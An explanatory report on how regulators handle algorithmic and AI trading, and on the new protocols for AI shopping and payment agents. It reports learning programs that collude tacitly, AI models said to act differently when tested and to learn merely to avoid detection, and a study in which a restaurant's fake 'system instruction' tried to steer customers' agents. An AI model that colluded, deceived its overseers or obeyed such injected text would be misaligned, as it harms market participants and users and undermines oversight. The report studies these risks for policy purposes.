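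### Europe's rules for algorithms

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, regulates how firms build and run trading programs, whereas an audit trail records what the programs did. The law has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept its rules on algorithms after leaving the EU. These rules cover any system in which a computer decides, with little or no human involvement, things such as whether to send an order, when, at what price or in what quantity. They exclude software that only passes orders to a trading venue.

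RTS 6, the regulation that sets limits on orders and requires alerts within five seconds, also requires firms to test an algorithm before it goes live. The firm must check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's systems and, in tests away from the live market, that it will not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must then introduce it cautiously, with limits on how much it can trade. Knight's new code might have passed ordinary tests, because the code worked and the fault lay in the server that never received it. A gradual release with a low limit on orders would have been more likely to contain the damage.

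Each year, the firm must assess its algorithms, its controls and the people responsible for them. Risk staff write a report, internal auditors (if the firm has any) check it, and senior managers approve it. The review also tests whether the systems can handle double the highest message count and double the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If a firm's busiest day in that period brought 40 million messages, it would test for 80 million.

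Under RTS 6, a firm's kill switch, called a "kill function", must work at every venue where the firm trades. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that in principle it can shut down one faulty program without stopping everything else. European trade reports to regulators carry one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that executed it. Investigators can therefore look into a particular program from the start, as well as the firm that ran it.

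In the EU, high-frequency firms must keep a time-ordered record of all their orders, including cancellations, and give it to regulators on request. The EU has no equivalent of the American audit trail, which routinely collects every order in one place, so its regulators depend more on firms keeping good records and knowing their own systems. In Britain, the FCA's 2025 review found gaps in compliance staff's knowledge of their firms' systems. The review relied largely on documents and meetings, so it is weak evidence of how firms' automatic checks would perform in a crisis.

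### The CFTC and the source code

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed a set of rules, Regulation Automated Trading. Firms that traded futures by algorithm would have had to keep every version of their source code and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. Trading records show only that a program cancelled an order, whereas the source code may show that somebody designed the program to cancel all such orders before they could trade.

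Trading firms consider their code their most valuable secret and feared that it would leak from government computers. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected that the plan would stop firms from contesting a demand for their code in court. The CFTC revised the plan in November 2016 so that staff would need either a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners, but this did not satisfy the critics.

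Another objection was that government inspectors would be unlikely to find dangers by browsing the code. A large trading system may contain millions of lines, and what it does also depends on its settings, its data and the other programs in the market. Knight's own programmers didn't notice the danger in the Power Peg code, though they had access to it for nine years after the firm stopped using it. Access would be more useful after an incident, when investigators know which program to examine and what to look for, and a subpoena is usually quick enough for that.

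The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020 and adopted three principles that December. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Each exchange decides what the principles require in practice, and the CFTC judges whether its choices are reasonable.

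CME already worked much like this in 2010, when its software rejected very large orders and paused trading in the E-mini. The principles place the duty on the exchange, which has the best view of its own market and can stop trading there. But the CFTC learns less about why a program behaves as it does, and an exchange that earns fees from heavy trading may be reluctant to set strict limits.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

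Citigroup's London trading business had been subject to RTS 6 for more than four years when one of its traders tried to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, described the error in notices published in May 2024. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

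A pop-up window displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed the whole list at once without reading it, which the system allowed. Automatic blocks then stopped $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was meant to sell it gradually over the rest of the day.

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. That was less than 1% of the order the algorithm had received, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%. It was a public holiday in Britain, so fewer people than usual were at work in London.

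A person had approved this trade, but the approval failed because the software mixed serious warnings with routine ones and let the trader clear them all together. Citigroup had blocks that worked on parts of the basket but none that rejected all of it. The system needed an absolute limit on the value of a whole basket. Even a limit of $10 billion, more than 170 times the intended sale, would have rejected the order. This gap is more surprising than Knight's because the industry had had much longer to learn about automatic limits.

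The gradual selling gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel. Citigroup's monitoring staff were meant to be a second line of defence, but the regulators found that they were too slow to escalate alerts. The five-second rule in RTS 6 governs how quickly an alert must appear, but it cannot ensure that the person who receives the alert recognises its importance.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Citigroup also lost about $48 million on the trades. In January 2024, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, began a joint review with national supervisors of how firms use automatic checks on orders. It cited the 2022 crash as a reason.

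### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

Citigroup could easily afford its fines, but Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that many trading firms could not pay for the damage their algorithms might do. Markets are so closely linked that one firm's error can spread far beyond its own trades, and a high-frequency firm may have little capital because it holds positions only briefly.

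Suppose a firm has $50 million, and a flaw in its software has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of losses to other people. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the firm can lose no more than its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. A firm that cares only about its own money would refuse to spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would save other people five times its cost.

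Yadav also argues that the usual legal tests fit algorithms badly. Fraud and manipulation cases generally require proof of intent, but a program may do something that nobody at the firm planned. Proving negligence requires showing what a careful firm would have done, which is difficult when even well-tested programs sometimes fail. Making firms pay regardless of fault would avoid both problems, but firms might still lack the money to pay. It could also discourage them from offering to trade.

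Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, had argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that when people who cause harm may be unable to pay for it, the law can require precautions in advance instead of relying on the threat of a lawsuit. The Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to limit their customers' trading, works on this principle. If a broker stops the firm in the example once it has $20 million at stake, the firm should be able to pay for most direct losses on its trades, and the broker's capital provides a further reserve.

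Limits do less for people outside the trade. When Knight's orders distorted share prices, other investors bought too high or sold too low. Knight survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days. Anyone who sold Swedish shares at the bottom of the 2022 fall also sold too low. Citigroup had plenty of money, but its British fines went to the regulators and the UK Treasury, not to those sellers.

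## 2024 to 2026: AI agents enter trading

Knight Capital's faulty program and Citigroup's selling algorithm both followed instructions that programmers had written, so investigators could later read those instructions and work out why the orders were sent. Some newer trading programs choose orders based on what they learned in training, so their code does not contain the strategy.

Jonathan Hall's speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) was a thought experiment about what such programs would do to markets if trading firms one day used them in place of human traders. Hall is a former trader and an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank of England that watches for threats to the whole financial system.

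### No rule to read

Anyone who read the main rule of the program that sold E-minis in the flash crash could have worked out that heavier trading would make it sell faster. A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, contains no rule that is as easy to read. It turns inputs into outputs through layers of weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. GPT-3, an early language model that Hall uses as an example, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights.

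Developers can build a trading agent from a neural network in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the program places orders in a real or simulated market and receives a score, usually its profit. The developers decide what the score measures. Training then makes actions that scored well more likely, which is how the program finds a strategy.

The other way starts with a large language model, which a technology company has already trained on huge amounts of text. The trading firm writes a prompt describing the task in ordinary words, gives the model news and prices, and connects it to software that can send orders. A language model usually needs a second or more to read a news story and respond, so it cannot compete in races that last microseconds. It is better suited to slower decisions, such as which shares a fund should hold.

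A small change to the prompt can change how an agent trades. If a share falls by 4%, an agent told to "cut losses early" might sell, while the same model told to "avoid unnecessary trading" might wait. Under RTS 6, the European rules on trading algorithms, someone has to authorise any substantial update to an algorithm, so a firm that uses a language model has to decide whether rewording a prompt counts as one. The supplier may also replace the model with a newer version, which could change the agent's behaviour even though the trading firm has changed nothing.

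Neural networks can also react strongly to tiny changes in their inputs. Hall describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices could flip a trading program from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. Anyone can see that the photograph still shows a panda, but a supervisor who sees a sudden decision to sell cannot easily tell whether the program has failed or has found something real in the prices. The supervisor would have to decide whether to stop the program without knowing which had happened.

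Some software tries to explain a network's decision by estimating which inputs mattered most. Hall warned that one simple explanation can fit several networks that behave differently, so a manager who relies on it may still be surprised by what the network does. He proposed holding the manager responsible when the network departs from the explanation. A firm that chose a complicated program when it could have used a simpler one should not be able to use that departure as an excuse.

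Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that AI agents' decisions can be explained at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, which the Princeton economist wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference at Jackson Hole, describes a problem of "asymmetric understanding". AI agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to translate an agent's decision rule into any concepts they have. Nobody could then check from outside whether the agent was pursuing the goal its owner intended.

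This argument is theoretical, and it may set too high a standard for supervisors, who never had a full explanation of human traders either. Hall points out that people are predictable to those who know how they tend to react, without anyone examining their brain cells. In the 1980s, compliance staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange learned each member's usual style and investigated sudden changes. Staff could monitor AI agents the same way, but the method works less well if an agent's habits change whenever somebody edits the prompt or retrains the program. A long record of calm trading may also be little help in predicting what an agent will do in a crash.

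### How far firms have gone

Firms have so far been cautious. According to Hall, in 2024 they used neural networks to look for patterns in prices, then wrote what they found into more conventional, predictable programs. An earlier survey by the Dutch markets regulator found that firms trading with their own money mostly used simpler statistical methods. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank conference that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*).

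The best figures come from a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies replied, and that 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. A firm could report more than one kind:

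| What the agents do | Firms that have them |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act alone, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. At most 9% of firms, or about nine, were using agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or starting payments, or planned to within a year. The results are self-reported and cover only firms that took part, so they may leave out a hedge fund with an unusually independent trading agent.

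Large trading firms described a similar situation in November. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying reporting by the *Financial Times*, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Under this policy, people presumably choose the strategy and conventional software carries it out, since most trading is automated and a person cannot be approving every order.

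Keeping a person in charge of the decision helps only if that person can judge the advice. The Citigroup trader was also in charge, and dismissed 711 warnings at once. An agent that reads thousands of documents before recommending a trade gives its manager even more to check, and a manager who has seen many good recommendations may stop checking.

Many firms do not fully understand the AI they already use. Outside companies supplied 53% of the systems that surveyed firms rated highly important, up from 35% in 2024, although the two surveys covered different groups of firms. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms told the regulators that they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. Nearly all the firms that answered the detailed questions had a company-wide AI policy, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously.

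The US Market Access Rule prevents this kind of dependence for a broker's order checks, but not for the trading program itself. A firm that rents a language model could therefore fully control its order limits but have very little control over the program that generates the orders.

### Programs that learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji, simulates a market in which a few learning programs trade against each other and know more than everyone else about what an asset is worth. The programs learn by trial and error to earn as much as they can. They cannot send each other messages, and nobody has told them to cooperate.

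An informed trader profits by buying an asset for less than it is worth, but each purchase pushes the price up. If every informed trader buys heavily, the price soon reaches the true value and the profit disappears. They would earn more in total if each bought only a little.

Suppose there are two such programs, and each can place a small order or a large one. The figures here are invented to show the logic:

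| Orders in one round | Profit of program A | Profit of program B |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | $100 | $100 |
| A large, B small | $130 | $40 |
| A small, B large | $40 | $130 |
| Both large | $60 | $60 |

If they traded only once, each program would earn more with a large order whatever the other did, so both would end up with $60. Over many rounds, a program can learn to react to the price. It cannot see its rival's orders, but if the price jumps further than two small orders would move it, the rival has probably placed a large one. The program then places large orders for three rounds. Its rival gained $30 by breaking the pattern but loses $40 in each of those rounds, $120 in all, so both programs learn to keep their orders small.

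Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. According to Hall's summary of the results, it appeared when there was little random trading to obscure the price signal. In some settings the programs earned almost as much as a fully coordinated cartel would have.

When there is a lot of random trading, a jump in the price no longer reveals a rival's trades. The programs still learned to trade too cautiously, more because of bad luck than strategy. Large orders would be more profitable on average, but their results vary widely from round to round. A program that loses money on its first few large orders may stop placing them, and then never gets the results that would show they are more profitable. A program that starts with lucky results keeps placing large orders and learns what they earn on average. Programs that underestimate large orders therefore take longer to correct the mistake than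 programs that overestimate them.

In both cases other traders were worse off. Prices reflected less of what the programs knew, and the market became less liquid.

These findings would make a case hard to prove. Chicago's investigators could look for traders who had arranged deals with each other, and prosecutors of spoofing look for someone who intended to cancel their orders. The simulated programs had no agreement and no intention to cheat, and each small order was legitimate. A full audit trail would record every order but not show whether the programs were holding back. Even the source code, which the CFTC once wanted to inspect, would contain only a general method for learning from profits. An investigator might have to run the trained program in a test market and see whether it punished a rival for competing.

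Hall also argued that a program that profits from predicting other traders' orders might learn to make a shock worse if it earns most when prices swing wildly. It might show no sign of this on ordinary days. Human traders can have the same motive, and laws against market abuse already apply to them. Hall gave no example of a program that had learned to worsen a shock.

### Following the crowd

Breeden's main concern about trading was that many agents might respond in the same way to the same event. Traders herd when they copy others instead of acting on their own information. An experiment can test whether language models do this more than people do.

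In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two economists at the Federal Reserve, gave language models a task that earlier researchers had set for finance professionals. In a simplified version, a share is worth either nothing or $100, with equal chances. Traders act one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint about the share's value. The hint is right 70% of the time.

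If the first trader buys, everyone can infer that the first hint was good, and the price rises to $70. If the second trader's hint is bad, the two hints cancel out, so the share is worth $50 to this trader, who should sell. A second trader who instead buys because the first one did is herding and will lose $20 on average.

The models relied on their private hints more than the professionals had, so they made fewer mistakes of this kind. If firms used the models for advice, there might be fewer bubbles in which people buy only because others are buying.

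Herding can also be profitable. In another version of the task, the price responds slowly because whoever sets it is unsure whether there has been any news. Two traders buy, and the price rises only to $55. A third trader knows there has been news but has a bad hint, which cancels one of the two good hints and leaves the share worth $70. This trader should buy at $55 despite the bad hint. When Hansen and Lee explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd in this way.

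A trading firm is quite likely to give its agent that instruction, so the reassuring result may not apply to the agents that matter most. Profitable herding can help prices adjust to news, but it can also mean that many firms buy or sell together.

Agents built on the same model can act together without copying anyone. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling $50 million of shares on a given day. On average, ten funds sell a total of $500 million a day. If the funds decide independently, between 4 and 16 of them sell on almost every day, so the total stays between $200 million and $800 million. Now suppose they all use one model, which produces the same decision for every fund from the same news. On nine days out of ten, no fund sells, and on the tenth day all 100 sell a total of $5 billion. The daily average is unchanged, but the total on the worst day is now larger than the $4.1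 billion sale that began on the afternoon of the flash crash.

A $60 million limit on each fund would not block any of these sales. Only someone who can see all the funds can see the pattern, and the orders alone would not show that the same model was behind them.

Real funds would not be this uniform, since they use different data, prompts and time horizons. Hall accepted that AI traders could be as varied as human ones, and thought they might even make markets more diverse at first. But he suspected they would grow more alike over time, because investors move their money to whatever performs best. He compared this to the mid-1990s, when banks and funds rushed to hire mathematicians and imitate the hedge fund LTCM. Financial crises in Asia and Russia then brought LTCM close to collapse, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. Traders in that episode became dangerously similar without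 AI, which supports Hall's point about incentives but is little evidence of how much AI would add.

### Project Logos and the limits of simulation

The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are building a larger test. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money between investments. Other simulated managers follow fixed rules. The three institutions will compare the two groups under the same conditions to see how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

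Comparing the language models with fixed-rule programs is useful because simple programs can herd too. If both groups sell together after a price fall, the cause may be something they share, such as a limit on losses. If only the language models do, the models themselves are a more likely cause. The project was still under way in November 2026.

Simulations have helped show how trouble could arise, but they are a poor guide to how often it would. The colluding programs could practise for very many rounds against the same few rivals in a market whose rules never changed. In a real market, a new competitor might undercut them before the collusion became stable, or a manager might notice that a program was passing up profits and retrain it. Real firms might also copy the successful program, which could make the problem worse.

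Hansen and Lee repeated a published experiment, so the language models they tested may have learned the right answers from accounts of it in their training data. A single instruction also affected their results, so results from one prompt may not hold for another, and trading firms keep their prompts secret.

Breeden cited evidence that some AI models behave differently because they are being tested. Taking questions after her speech, she compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*. Trading firms have relied on pre-release tests since long before AI agents, and RTS 6 requires them. If an agent behaves well in tests but not in the market, limits on its live orders become more important.

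### What supervisors propose

Breeden, talking about payments as well as trading, said that relying on a person to approve every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". In trading, people stopped approving individual orders years ago, so her remark describes current practice for orders. Dropping this approval would be a bigger change for decisions about strategy, which the large firms still leave to people.

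She suggested that markets might need new guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Market-wide halts already work whatever the cause of a fall. A kill switch for only the faulty model would be more precise, but somebody would first have to know which orders came from it. European trade reports include a code for the algorithm behind a trade, but each firm assigns its own codes, so they would not show whether algorithms at 40 firms all used the same language model. Switching off many traders at once also leaves fewer orders to trade against, as some firms' own shutdowns probably did in the Treasury market in October 2014.

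Breeden also suggested building public goals, such as a stable market, into agents' objectives. Hall had made a similar suggestion in 2024, that developers might train an agent to follow a regulator's or exchange's rule book. He saw a risk that the agent would learn only to avoid getting caught, so tests would have to distinguish this from following the rules. Firms would also need to repeat the training, because a network can forget old lessons as it learns new ones. Hall also wanted ordinary protections, including loss limits, constant monitoring and a kill switch. He recommended stress tests that search for hidden behaviour, such as a tendency to make a shock worse.

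Hall's public warnings have since become more pointed, while the Bank's view of the current situation has changed little. In October 2025 he told a committee of MPs that the Bank saw no threat from AI in financial markets to the system as a whole at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a speech on November 11, 2026, called *Principals and Agents*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month the Financial Policy Committee still considered agents' use in the most important financial functions limited. It wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

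### Whether the existing rules are enough

The FCA has been more confident in the rules it already has. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that it would apply them to AI agents. They include the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm, and the consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, concluded that there was no reason to rush into writing rules and that the regulator's focus on outcomes was the right foundation.

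There is a good case for this view in trading. The European and British rules on algorithms apply to a language model that decides on orders as well as to a simple formula, so an agent that sends orders already needs limits, live monitoring and a kill switch. British regulators fined Citigroup more than £61 million without a special rule for the program involved. A rule written for the AI models of 2026 might also be out of date within a year or two.

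But these rules apply to one firm at a time. In the example of the 100 funds, every fund stays within its limit, every kill switch works and every senior manager can show that the agent did its job. The market still has to absorb $5 billion of sales, and there is nobody to hold responsible. The Financial Policy Committee also warned that harm could arise even if each system worked as intended, and the Mills Review expected risks to move from individual firms towards the whole system. Breeden said that regulators must keep asking whether rules that don't depend on the type of technology are sufficient, and that more sophisticated ways of holding people accountable may be necessary.

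Brunnermeier would go further and divide markets into segments, so that people have somewhere to trade if the machines' behaviour becomes impossible to follow. The New York Stock Exchange's slow mode was a modest version of this in 2010, but many sell orders went to faster exchanges. A human fallback would need rules to stop orders from bypassing it in a crisis. It would also need enough people who still knew how to trade, and somebody would have to pay them during the long periods when machines were cheaper.

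## 2024 to 2026: websites, APIs and payments are rebuilt for AI agents

An AI agent that trades shares joins a market that already suits computers. An agent that buys shoes has to use websites and payment systems that companies designed for a person with a screen and a bank card. Since late 2024, technology and payment companies have been publishing protocols, or shared technical rules, to replace parts of that design. Four of them cover different stages of an agent's work:

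| Protocol | Who started it | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic | How an agent uses outside tools and data |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google | How agents send each other messages and tasks |
| Web Bot Auth | Engineers at Cloudflare and Google | How an automated visitor proves who runs it |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | How an agent proves what its user authorised |

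AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". That purchase could pass through all four protocols, but many real purchases will need only one or two.

### Reaching the shop

The agent first needs to check the price. Before MCP, developers usually had to write a separate connection between each AI model and each service. With MCP, the shop runs a server that lists its tools, such as "search products" or "check price". The agent's language model chooses a tool and fills in details such as the shoe's style and size, and the server sends back the result.

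In MCP's earlier design, a server often had to remember its session with each agent, so later requests had to reach a machine with access to that memory. A version released in July 2026, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls the largest revision since the launch, removed this need. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, the server now checks and processes each request independently. Any free machine can answer, which makes it easier to serve many agents. The new version also more closely follows OAuth, a common system for giving an app limited access to an account without handing over the password.

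Separate requests are easy to check individually. But anyone who wants to know what an agent did over a week has to link hundreds of them, so the company running the server needs to log which account sent each one.

The shop may have its own agent, and A2A lets the two agents communicate. Each agent publishes a card listing what it can do. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", as the Agentic AI Foundation puts it. The first stable version, in March 2026, added a way for agents to sign their cards to prove whose they are.

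A2A covers the messages but not what an agent does between receiving one and replying, according to another page from the Agentic AI Foundation. If the shop's agent answers that size 9 is in stock at $92, the buyer's agent cannot tell whether it checked the warehouse or guessed. By April 2026, more than 150 organisations supported A2A, according to *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* from the Linux Foundation, which hosts the project. That figure does not measure how many messages agents exchange or how many purchases they make.

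If the agent visits the shop's ordinary website instead, the shop may want to know who sent it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that automated visitors sign their requests. The company that runs the agent signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine. In a later version of the draft, which the IETF standards body circulates, the company publishes its public keys at a fixed web address, and the agent includes their location in each request.

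The shop can use the signature to check which company runs the agent, but not which user sent it or whether it will behave well. The proposal is still a draft, and signing is voluntary.

### Approving a purchase in advance

Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins.

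AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed digital statements of what an agent may do. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the money. An "open" mandate sets conditions for a purchase that has not happened yet, while a "closed" one covers a specific cart. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how an agent buys something while its user is away. With invented prices for the shoes, the steps are:

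1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One describes the shoes, and the other sets a limit of $100 and names a card.
2. A "trusted surface" shows both mandates to the user. This is a screen run by conventional software, with no language model involved. The user approves the mandates, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them with the user's key. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
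3. The user leaves. Two weeks later the price falls to $92 and the agent fills a cart. The shop signs the cart to confirm the goods and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this exact cart and signs them with its own key.
5. The provider of the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with the user's limits. If it complies, the wallet issues a payment token, sometimes after consulting the card network.
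6. The shop checks that the cart has not changed and that it meets the user's conditions, then requests the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the $92. It sends a signed receipt to the agent, the wallet and the card network. The shop sends the agent a signed receipt for the goods.

The closed mandates also contain a hash of the cart, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone changed the price from $92 to $93, the hash would no longer match and the checks would fail. AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so conventional software must run every check, even at a company that uses a language model for the rest of the sale.

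The user takes part only in step 2. If the shop is unsure whether its goods fit the request, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart. AP2 also has a mode in which the user stays throughout and approves the exact goods and price, which is close to ordinary online shopping.

Some conditions are easier to check than others. Another example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A program can compare a price with $1,000, but it cannot check "close" until someone defines it, for instance as a list of seating blocks. AP2 requires an exact test for every kind of condition. The agent therefore has to define "close" for the user, who has to notice on the approval screen if the agent has chosen the wrong blocks.

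### Cancelling a mandate and settling a dispute

AP2's main specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes no procedure for withdrawing a signed mandate if the user no longer wants the shoes. It recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task, but if the shoes might take a month to get cheaper, the mandate has to stay valid for a month. The user could tell the agent to stop or ask the wallet to refuse the payment, but whether this works depends on how each company has built its service.

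A similar weakness affects repeat purchases. An agent must not reuse an open mandate unless its first attempt has failed, but this rule relies on the agent to follow it. If a faulty agent took the same mandate to two shops, each would see a valid approval for shoes under $100, and the user might pay $92 to one and $95 to the other. The wallet has to issue a token for each payment, so it is better placed than either shop to catch the second payment.

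Several companies each keep part of the record of a purchase. The shop has the checkout mandate and its receipt, while the wallet, the card network and the payment processor can have the payment mandate and its receipt. Each company sees only the conditions it needs to check, which protects the user's privacy. Only the agent would normally hold both sets of documents, and neither receipt goes straight to the user. A user who suspects the agent made a mistake may therefore have to ask the agent's own developer for the evidence.

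Together, the records can show what the user approved and what each company saw, and their overlapping signatures make them hard to dispute. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related set of rules for online shops, the checkout mandate must include the shop's signed offer, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, so neither side can later claim that the price was different.

AP2 does not settle who pays when something goes wrong. Its documentation lists the candidates, including the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the payment network, and says the protocol should supply evidence to help payment networks decide. The specification does not say how long companies must keep these records or how they should use them in a dispute. Breeden has also raised questions about consent and liability.

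### Other ways to pay

Several other protocols compete with AP2 or complement it. Also in September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which connects a chatbot to a shop's checkout so that the user can buy without leaving the conversation. The shop receives a payment token from Stripe. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signatures as Web Bot Auth to help shops recognise agents.

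Another system, x402, comes from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and suits small payments between programs. When an agent requests something from a website, the site replies with a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment in digital currency attached. AP2's developers have published sample code that lets an agent pay through x402 under an AP2 mandate while its user is away.

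### Replying first beats offering better quality

Protocols can keep a purchase within a user's limits, but the agent still has to choose well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, tested how well agents choose in a simulated market where AI agents represented both the customers and the businesses.

The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. In the restaurant market, each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, sent them messages, received offers and paid for one. The researchers ran each test five times.

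They scored a purchase as its value to the customer minus its price. The value was twice the average price of the dishes if the order met every requirement, and zero otherwise. Suppose the dishes cost $11 on average and the customer requires outdoor seating. An order that meets every requirement is then worth $22, so buying it for $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. Paying $8 at a restaurant without outdoor seating leaves the customer $8 worse off.

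When the agents received the three best matches for each request, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search. Even so, the leading companies' models beat choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes and choosing the cheapest of them without checking features.

When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many the search returned.

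The researchers also found that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. They estimate that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. This bias may help explain why longer lists did harm. An agent that contacts more unsuitable restaurants is more likely to hear from one of them first, and may accept its offer before a better one arrives.

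If real shopping agents behave this way, a restaurant could gain more from replying faster than from serving better food, and would have a reason to pay for speed, as trading firms did. The simulated market had no rule favouring early offers, so the preference came from the models or from how the researchers set them up.

The size of the effect in current agents is uncertain. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the test of longer lists. They used basic agents and thought the agents' design might partly explain the harm from extra choice. A developer could also tell an agent to collect several offers before choosing, but a user would have to know about the bias to ask for this.

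Bansal and colleagues also tried to manipulate the agents. In one test, a restaurant's description included a fake "system instruction" for customers' agents to always choose that restaurant. A payment mandate would offer little protection against this, because if the restaurant's offer met the customer's conditions, every signature in AP2 would be valid and every check would pass.

### Amazon and the agents it does not want

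Some companies would rather keep outside agents off their websites. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to do next.

Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string, so Amazon could not easily block it. Amazon's lawyer demanded in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity stop, and accused it of refusing to operate openly. Amazon sued a few days later and accused Perplexity of trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*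 (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

Both companies had money at stake. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and its efforts to sell customers extra products, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon had also launched its own AI agents.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main American law against hacking, and on a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. A higher court suspended the order while Perplexity appealed.

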